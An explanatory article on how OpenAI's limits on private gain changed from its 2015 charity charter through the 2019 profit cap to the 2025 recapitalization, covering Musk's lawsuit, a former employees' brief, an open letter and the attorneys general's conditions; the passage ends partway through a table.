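# Critics of OpenAI's restructuring on private gain, the nonprofit mission and Sam Altman's pay

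## How OpenAI limited private gain, and how the limits changed

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in December 2015 as a charitable research laboratory with no shareholders and, in its first years, no products. By November 2026 investors valued its business at $1.25 trillion. A nonprofit still appoints the business's directors. Critics, including Musk, former employees and some law professors, argue that the money now going to executives, staff and investors has undermined OpenAI's founding purpose. OpenAI replies that it could not pursue that purpose without that money.

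### The founding documents

A charity's directors have a legal duty to serve the charitable purpose set out in its founding documents. OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and later attached it to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the California Attorney General. The certificate states that OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. The same article of the certificate contains the sentence at the centre of the dispute: "The corporation is not organized for the private gain of any person."

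OpenAI rewrote the purpose in April 2020 but kept the words about private gain. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI staff, quotes the newer wording as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The purpose concerns what AGI does for people, so OpenAI could in principle fulfil it without building AGI itself.

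Two further articles of the 2015 certificate have more practical effect. One irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to its purpose and bars any of its income or assets from ever benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If the nonprofit closes, whatever remains after its debts must pass to another charity or to a government. Under the other article, the nonprofit has no capital stock, so nobody can own a piece of it.

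These clauses follow the general American rule for charities. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, under which OpenAI received its exemption in November 2016, allows a charity to pay reasonable salaries for real work but not to distribute its profits to insiders. OpenAI's bylaws similarly allow the board to approve an executive's pay only after finding it "just and reasonable". A large salary therefore does not necessarily break the rule, but a dividend to a founder would.

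Not for Private Gain reproduces a May 2015 email in which Altman imagined a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world while "the people working on it get startup-like compensation if it works". But according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI said in its application for tax exemption that it had no plans to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or to play a role in developing commercial products. It later did both. Simon Willison, a programmer who compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings, found the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" still there in 2021, two years after the first investors had come in.

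### The 2019 structure and the profit cap

OpenAI brought in investors because donations fell short. OpenAI (2024) says that it received $137 million in cash donations, and that it estimated in 2019 that it would need to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. Most of that would pay for computing power. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took over 17,000 times as much computation as GPT-1 had in 2018, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to the California Attorney General. The other reason given in the letter is that OpenAI was competing for engineers with companies that could offer them shares.

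On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff. The bar on private gain applies to a charity's own income and assets, so a charity may hold a stake in a business that pays outside investors if it receives fair value for what it puts in and the arrangement serves its purpose. OpenAI maintains that it met this test. It says the nonprofit transferred assets to the subsidiary and received in return a capped stake, which an independent valuation put at fair market value, plus a right to whatever profit was left once everyone else had reached their limit.

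The nonprofit's board kept control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's duty to the Charter, OpenAI's published statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Investors also received notice that the company had no obligation to make a profit.

The profit cap then limited how much each investor or employee could take out. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times the money they put in. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion before the cap applied. If that investor's share of the profits had come to $3 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion. If the share had come to $900 million, the nonprofit would have received none of it. The cap therefore had little effect unless OpenAI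 was extraordinarily successful. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so if all of it carried the 100-fold limit, those investors could have collected more than $10 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit.

Later caps were lower, though it is hard to establish by how much. OpenAI negotiated them separately with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, cites Altman as putting the cap in "single digits" by 2021, apparently for new investments. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If those reports were right, the cap would have doubled roughly every four years and grown sixfold in ten. It would still have limited quick profits, but the longer investors waited for their returns, the less it would have restricted them.

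Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI counted every decision about payouts to investors and employees as such a conflict.

The new structure let OpenAI offer employees the startup-like pay that Altman had mentioned in his 2015 email. Technology companies commonly pay part of their wages in stock, which is worth little if the company fails and a great deal if it grows. OpenAI could now offer something close to that, a capped share of profits. The people building the technology gained a personal stake in the company's commercial value, which the charity alone could not have given them.

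In written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, which Not for Private Gain quotes, Altman listed nonprofit control, the profit caps and a board with a majority of independent directors among the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. He added that AGI was reserved "for the Nonprofit to govern".

### From the 2024 plan to the recapitalization

On December 27, 2024, nineteen months after that testimony, OpenAI proposed to give up most of this arrangement. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The PBC would issue ordinary stock and would replace the nonprofit in charge, to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become rich through its shares in the PBC, at a valuation set by independent advisers. It would hire its own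 staff and pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI's reason was again its need for capital. Its competitors were spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The later letter to the California Attorney General said more bluntly that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the unusual structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change soon. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in the last two rounds could demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed nonprofit control by certain deadlines.

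This explains the wish for ordinary stock better than it explains the end of nonprofit control. Not for Private Gain pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI had never said why simplifying its shares required the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI's one direct argument was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The critics thought the structure was meant to keep the board from doing so.

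On May 5, 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all, but it still planned to remove the profit cap. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not make sense in a world with many AGI companies. He also wrote that making AI available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions.

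The argument about competition has some merit, since a company with strong rivals is less likely to earn enough profit to reach a 100-fold cap. But by several accounts investors insisted on removing the cap, so they presumably saw some real chance of reaching it, particularly those who had invested later under lower caps.

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025, after further negotiation and subject to conditions from both attorneys general. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks.

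### Who owns the company now

OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* values Microsoft's holding at about $135 billion, compared with just over $13 billion invested since 2019, a tenfold gain on paper.

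All of them, including employees, now own the same kind of stock, with no cap on returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the old caps in exchange for about a quarter of every increase in value, starting from the first dollar. It does better under the new terms if OpenAI is merely successful, and probably worse if OpenAI captures the enormous wealth its founders talked about. The break-even point depends on the caps in private contracts, so an outsider can't easily calculate it.

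The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would restore some of the nonprofit's lost claim on very large gains, but how much is unclear because OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant".

The company has since raised much more. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) describes a $122 billion round in March 2026 and another $11 billion reportedly received on November 6. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC, put the November total at $15 billion.

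OpenAI's latest published percentages date from October 2025. New shares normally dilute existing holders, so the Foundation's 26% is best read as a starting point. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, an undiluted 26% would be worth $325 billion, and the Foundation's actual stake, excluding the warrant, is probably worth somewhat less. The last firm figure comes from a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The filing values the Foundation's holdings at $167 billion on December 31, 2025, made up of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. That made it the largest American charity by assets. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during it.

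### Money, control and motive

People arguing about OpenAI often confuse three questions: who receives the money, who controls the company, and what motivates its leaders. The answers to the first two have changed independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Who controls the business | What investors and staff can earn | What the nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity alone, 2015–2019 | Nonprofit's board | Reasonable pay | Everything |
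| Capped profit, 2019–2025 | Nonprofit's board | Profit shares up to a cap | A capped stake and all profit above the caps |
| Plan of December 2024 (abandoned) | PBC's own board | Ordinary stock | Shares without control |
| Since October 2025 | Nonprofit, which appoints and removes the PBC's directors | Ordinary stock | 26% at closing, plus the warrant |

The objection that investors can now make unlimited profits is about money, so the nonprofit's continued control does not answer it. The foundation's $167 billion value also does not show that anyone is steering the company towards its mission.

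The Foundation can replace the PBC's directors at any time, though it holds only about a quarter of the stock. But when the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, and a second was due to leave that board within a year. The shared directors put the mission first when they act for the Foundation and weigh it against shareholders' returns when they act for the PBC, except on safety and security, where a condition from the California Attorney General requires them to consider only the mission.

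In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its formal power to remove Altman as chief executive, but virtually all of OpenAI's employees took his side and he was back within days. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations later attributed the employees' support to their financial stakes in the company. OpenAI called that an "outrageous claim" with "zero support".

The stakes were real, but an ownership table is weak evidence of whether they decided anyone's loyalty. Altman's lack of equity may likewise be some evidence of what he wants from the job, but it doesn't change what the other shareholders receive.

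## Musk's lawsuit and the former employees' brief

Musk sued OpenAI over private gain in February 2024, six years after leaving its board. The case went to trial in April 2026, and Musk lost because the jury and the judge found that he had sued too late. They did not decide whether anyone at OpenAI had profited wrongly.

### Musk's argument

The argument starts with Musk's donations, which Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who heard the case at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, put at about $38 million in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on January 15, 2026. That included $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, which Musk kept paying until September 2020. Musk gave the same total in testimony. Other accounts put the total at $44 million or $45 million, and Fortune (2025) traces the higher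 figure to Musk's lawyer.

Musk says the gifts came with two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use. No written contract contains these terms. When Gonzalez Rogers asked at a hearing in February 2025 why anyone would give tens of millions of dollars without one, Musk's lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust".

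According to Musk, OpenAI's leaders renewed the promise when he began to doubt it. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing about restructuring, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman, now OpenAI's president, sent a similar assurance.

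The last step in Musk's argument is that they broke the promise and grew rich by doing so. In 2019 OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary and moved into it all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property, which Musk calls stealing a charity.

Musk filed his first lawsuit in a California state court on February 29, 2024, and withdrew it in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He filed a federal suit in August, which grew to 26 claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them early, including racketeering and breach of an express contract, and Musk dropped another contract claim in October 2025. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached a jury.

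One claim was breach of charitable trust, which means using assets given for a charitable purpose for something else. To win on it, Musk had to show that he intended to create a trust, that he put property into it and that its purpose was charitable. The other was unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit received at someone else's expense. It does not require a formal contract. Musk said that there had been an implied agreement and that OpenAI had kept the benefit of his money without honouring it.

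### Whether a donor can sue

Money given to a charity belongs to the charity, and the donor normally loses any legal say over it. The state attorney general, acting for the public, polices how the charity uses it. Courts have kept the right to sue narrow partly to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

California allows some exceptions. In 1964 its Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue as well, because leaving all enforcement to the attorney general had proved impractical. In 2005 an appeals court applied this ruling to let a foundation sue over a chair in heart and chest surgery that it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. The foundation said the university had taken the money without appointing a qualified person. The terms of the gift specified how the money was to be used, so the donor had something definite to enforce.

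It was much less clear whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued because she considered that question "a toss-up", according to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered Musk an early trial on it. Fortune (2025) reported that she strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the restructuring if a trust did exist.

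OpenAI (2025) asked her that October to decide the case without a trial. Its motion described Musk's money as unrestricted general support, and noted that OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts. It also argued that Musk had not, strictly speaking, given OpenAI any cash. He had paid the money into donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and into YC.org, and they had passed it on to OpenAI. Donor-advised funds give the donor an immediate tax deduction and take legal ownership of the money. YC.org handled OpenAI's donations before OpenAI had its own tax exemption.

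Gonzalez Rogers rejected the second argument in her January order. She reasoned that if donors lost the right to sue by giving through an intermediary, many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce. On the first argument, she held that a gift can create a trust even when its purpose matches the charity's general mission, and that a jury should hear the evidence on whether Musk had attached conditions.

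Her view of donors' rights can be challenged. She relied on a 2012 restatement of American trust law that lists donors among those who may sue. The 1959 version expressly excluded them, and OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change.

### The evidence on private gain

The most damaging documents came from Brockman's personal files. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over control, Brockman wrote: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same entry, he complained that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "the economics". In November, around the time Musk heard at a meeting that the others were still committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they turned OpenAI into a b-corp (a for-profit company with a social purpose) three months later, he added, "then it was a lie". Days later, under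 the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

These notes are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich and doubted the assurances Musk was getting, but weaker evidence that his wish for money caused the restructuring sixteen months later. Brockman gave another motive in the same notes, writing that "the true answer is that we want [Musk] out". By then, all the founders, including Musk, were also discussing how to raise more money than donations could bring in. Brockman also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". A jury could have read that as a sign of conscience or as proof that he knew it was wrong.

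By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, and he had invested no money to get it. He had also held an interest in Altman's family office, the private firm that manages Altman's wealth, and this could have given him a personal reason to side with Altman. Brockman answered that pay was secondary to the mission.

The stake leaves little doubt that there was very large private gain. The dispute is over whether it came at the charity's expense. Startups commonly pay staff in stock, and OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit received fair value for what it put into the business. Musk argues that the nonprofit was never free to put its assets into such a business.

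The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California order also contains firmer figures on the profit cap than OpenAI had published. OpenAI's corporate witness put the subsidiary's overall cap "north of $250 billion". The 2019 investors alone could not have collected nearly so much, so the figure probably includes later ones. Microsoft's terms were as follows:

| Microsoft's investment | Most it could collect | Multiple |
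|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, July 2019 | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion, March 2021 | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion, January 2023 | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The press reports of a cap that grew by 20% a year were therefore right, at least for Microsoft's largest investment. Musk overstated when he called the cap "illusory", since it was six times the money invested, but $250 billion was a very high threshold for a charity to wait for. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap. In March 2019 Altman had written to Musk that investors knew "they should never expect a profit".

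In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is the tax-law term for a charity serving private interests. OpenAI was therefore considering ending nonprofit control almost three years before it publicly proposed doing so, at least partly because of legal risk. The quoted phrase fits the critics' view that the commercial business had become hard to reconcile with a charity's duties, though it may only reflect a lawyer's routine caution.

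### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's response focused largely on Musk. In 2017 and early 2018, Musk had himself proposed commercial structures, including a for-profit in which he would hold a majority, and a merger with his car company, Tesla. In an email, he suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI says that Musk left after the other founders refused to give him control, and that he objected to the for-profit only once it had succeeded without him.

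Musk now runs xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company. OpenAI had countersued on similar grounds in April 2025. In April 2026, shortly before the trial, it asked the attorneys general to investigate Musk.

OpenAI also said Musk's donations were "spent exactly as intended and in service of the mission", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Most of the money had arrived before the assurances of late 2017, since Musk gave just under $10 million after resigning from the board in February 2018. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the donations came without conditions and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind.

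The evidence about Musk's motives weakens his claim that he gave money on the firm condition that OpenAI would never become a business. It is not conclusive, because Musk also insisted in those discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Even if Musk, as a rival, has selfish reasons for suing, he could still be right about what happened to the charity's assets.

Because so little was in writing, much depended on whom the jury believed. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said in closing that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman and nobody supported Musk.

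### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They therefore did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

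The jury was advisory, so it made a recommendation and the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, made the decision. She accepted the finding at once. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, counted from when he learned, or should have learned, what had happened. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were in August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he understood the extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public.

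The jurors gave no reasons, but the record contained ample evidence for their finding. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk replied once, asking Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He also testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled".

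Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". He is right that it did not settle whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves improperly, but wrong to present it as beyond question that they did. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an academic commentary from the University of Western Australia, describes such a verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". It adds that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their rules. The attorneys general were not parties to the suit, so the finding does not limit what they can do.

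Reports differ on how much money Musk sought. The Decoder (2026) gives $134 billion, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) gives $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, gives up to $180 billion in "ill-gotten gains" from OpenAI and Microsoft. Even the lowest figure is about 3,500 times what Musk donated, because he claimed the defendants' gains rather than his own losses. No court settled on an amount. Musk said before the trial that any damages should go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to undo the reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

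Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Swift (2026) reported on the day of the verdict that his lawyers were already preparing the appeal. It is unclear whether they have since filed it. An appeal would probably depend on when a reasonable donor should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove that a trust existed, and OpenAI could again dispute his right to sue.

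In July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead to a hearing of the lawsuit's separate antitrust claims over the alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. Those claims concern competition between AI companies, and a ruling on them would not settle whether OpenAI misused charitable assets.

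### The former employees' brief

On April 11, 2025, a year before the trial, twelve former OpenAI employees asked Gonzalez Rogers to accept an amicus brief, a submission by people who are not parties to a case. In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, Goldman (2025) reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. The group included Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo.

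The former employees were mainly concerned with who would control OpenAI, which was then still planning to let the business run itself. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* quotes their argument that the nonprofit giving up its authority would "fundamentally violate its mission". They said that OpenAI had promised nonprofit control when it recruited staff. Their complaint therefore resembled Musk's, except that they had contributed work rather than money.

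One of the twelve, the former researcher Todor Markov, added a declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about OpenAI's exit agreements. Those agreements had barred departing staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Markov's accusation concerned honesty rather than money, but it was relevant to the same dispute because, without a nonprofit in charge, the public would depend more heavily on the word of OpenAI's executives.

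Several news reports described the former employees as siding with Musk, though they distanced themselves from him. They were defending nonprofit control, not Musk's claim that he had been cheated, and a verdict in his favour would have paid them nothing. Any who still held profit shares in OpenAI might have been financially worse off if they had succeeded, since the plan they opposed would also have removed the cap on those shares.

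Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues in the motions before her. OpenAI had asked her to dismiss many of Musk's claims, and at that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. More testimony about what OpenAI had promised its staff could not affect that decision. She therefore did not rule on whether the former employees were telling the truth.

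She issued that order on May 1, 2025. Four days later, after its talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the plan the former employees had opposed.

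## The open letter and the attorneys general's decisions

On April 17, 2025, less than a week after the former employees offered their brief to the court, a larger group wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The group asked them to stop OpenAI from removing its business from the nonprofit's control, as it was still planning to do. Unlike Musk, the attorneys general did not have to show that a donor was entitled to sue.

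### Why the attorneys general can act

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to sue on their own behalf, so state law gives the attorney general the job of suing for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's authority comes from OpenAI's presence there. California law makes its attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation, even when they incorporated elsewhere.

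An attorney general can enforce a charity's whole purpose, while a donor can at most enforce the terms of a particular gift. Not for Private Gain cited a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court ruling that people who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Under the ruling, a transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake approved it.

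The attorneys general can also choose not to act. Musk asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue in the attorney general's name, and the office refused in April 2025. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the office said that questions about the nonprofit's tax exemption were for the Internal Revenue Service. The office continued its own investigation, which had been running for about a year.

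### The open letter

Ten of the signatories had worked at OpenAI. They included Page Hedley, whose name came first, and five of the twelve people behind the amicus brief. Three signatories were Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The law professors who signed included Michael Dorff of the University of California, Los Angeles, who has written a book on public benefit corporations.

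They listed six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure that the plan would remove or put in doubt:

- Profit ranks below the charitable purpose.
- OpenAI's leaders owe a fiduciary duty to that purpose, and the attorneys general can enforce it.
- Investors' profits have a cap, and everything above it goes to the nonprofit.
- A majority of the board is independent.
- AGI, if OpenAI builds it, belongs to the nonprofit.
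- OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and will start assisting it. This "stop-and-assist" promise comes from the Charter.

Some of these losses were less certain than others. OpenAI had not disclosed its plans for the board's independence or the stop-and-assist promise, and the end of the profit cap had so far been reported only in the press.

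OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would receive shares at a fair valuation. The signatories replied that the nonprofit existed to make AGI go well for people, and that no sum of money could buy back the influence it had by controlling a leading developer. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also pointed out that the promised shares would only replace the nonprofit's existing financial interest, so it might receive nothing for giving up control.

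The argument is persuasive because OpenAI's purpose is so specific. A charity that sells its hospital can pay for treatment elsewhere, but one that sold control of OpenAI could not buy another company like it. However, control does little for the mission if the board cannot use it, and the board's most dramatic attempt to do so, the dismissal of Altman in 2023, was reversed within days. The signatories seem to have recognised this problem, since they asked the attorneys general to give the board its own staff and budget, and to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure.

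They also drew up 13 questions for the attorneys general to put to OpenAI. In two of them, the signatories asked which directors were taking part in the decision, what conflicts of interest each had, and whether any would receive equity in the new company. Equity would have given a director a personal reason to vote for the restructuring.

### Whether competing serves the mission

OpenAI argued that it needed conventional equity to compete. The signatories answered that a charity does not exist to win market share, and that beating rivals would serve the mission only if people were better off with OpenAI reaching AGI first. They doubted that people would be, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give a safety team 20% of OpenAI's computing power. They argued that OpenAI's legal duty to humanity best distinguished it from its competitors, and that the plan would remove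 this duty. If the fear was that a Chinese company would reach AGI first, they said, OpenAI could help another American developer instead.

The signatories' argument about legal duty is strong. Their list of lapses is weaker evidence, because they did not compare OpenAI's record with those of Google or other rivals. They also gave too little weight to OpenAI's need to pay for computing power. The Charter, which they quoted in support, states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turns out. A nonprofit in full control of a laboratory that could not afford computing power would have little such influence.

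Later fundraising supports part of the critics' case. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in March 2026 with the nonprofit still formally in charge, so investors evidently did not need the nonprofit to give up all control. But OpenAI had already removed the cap on investors' profits, so the round doesn't show that it could have raised as much with the cap in place.

### The follow-up and OpenAI's letter

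OpenAI announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. A week later Hedley, Dorff and three others wrote to the attorneys general again. Not for Private Gain (2025) called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" but argued that voting control would not make the PBC's directors put the mission first.

They reasoned that, by default, a PBC's directors must balance profit against the public benefit no matter who elected them. If the directors decided in a particular case that the balance favoured profit, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but their replacements would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The old subsidiary had avoided this problem because its operating agreement placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit, and the nonprofit managed the business directly.

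The same gap would limit the attorneys general. They can enforce the duties of the nonprofit's directors, but the PBC's directors owe no duty to the mission for them to enforce. Only large shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC for neglecting its public benefit, and the signatories wrote that there was no reported case of this. They proposed writing the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation and backing it with either stronger powers for the nonprofit or a separate enforcement system.

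OpenAI's May 15 letter to the California Attorney General addresses some of the same issues, but it responds to a separate petition, filed on April 9 by a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. The coalition had asked California to halt the restructuring, value the charity's assets and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was planning neither a sale nor a conversion. It said that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and that the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for a sale or a change of mission.

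OpenAI denied that benefits to employees and investors amounted to a misuse of charitable assets, and argued that employees' stakes served the mission by helping it recruit. It cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The example supports the general point that a charity may run a business, but the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright, so it does not have to share the profits with outside investors.

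OpenAI also confirmed that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns and the interests of people the company affected. It was therefore offering the nonprofit considerable power over who sat on the PBC's board, but it was not changing the duty that Hedley, Dorff and the others had objected to three days earlier.

### What the two offices decided

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and retained the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Each office agreed not to object to the recapitalization on certain conditions, but neither document is a ruling that it was lawful. California also reserved all its rights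 in case OpenAI had supplied inaccurate information.

The conditions are largely the same in both states. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains these main terms:

- **Mission:** The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish the Charter as its guiding principles.
- **Safety:** On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions in this area. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
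- **Independence:** Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning that they do not work for the company and have no interest that could compromise their judgement.
- **Appointment:** The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- **Notice:** The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own rights.

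OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and to meet regularly with the California attorney general's office. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The memorandum does not mention the profit cap. On executive pay, it requires only that the PBC's compensation committee consist of independent directors. This keeps Altman off the committee but does not limit what it can award. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement mentions neither subject. Not for Private Gain (2026) reports that Delaware's full statement does include the committee requirement, but its paragraph-by-paragraph review of both agreements contains no term on the cap.

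Jennings wanted the nonprofit to receive fair financial treatment, and California relied on an assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". Both attorneys general therefore appear to have treated the nonprofit's claim on profits above the cap as an asset it could exchange at a fair price, whereas the signatories had wanted to keep the cap itself.

Measured against the six safeguards, the result was mixed:

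| Safeguard | Outcome | Position since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the purpose | Partly kept | Applies to the PBC's directors only on safety and security |
| Enforceable duty to the purpose | Partly kept | The attorneys general can enforce it against the nonprofit's directors, who no longer manage the business |
| Profit cap | Dropped | Ordinary stock with no limit on returns |
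| Majority-independent board | Kept | The PBC's board decides who counts as independent |
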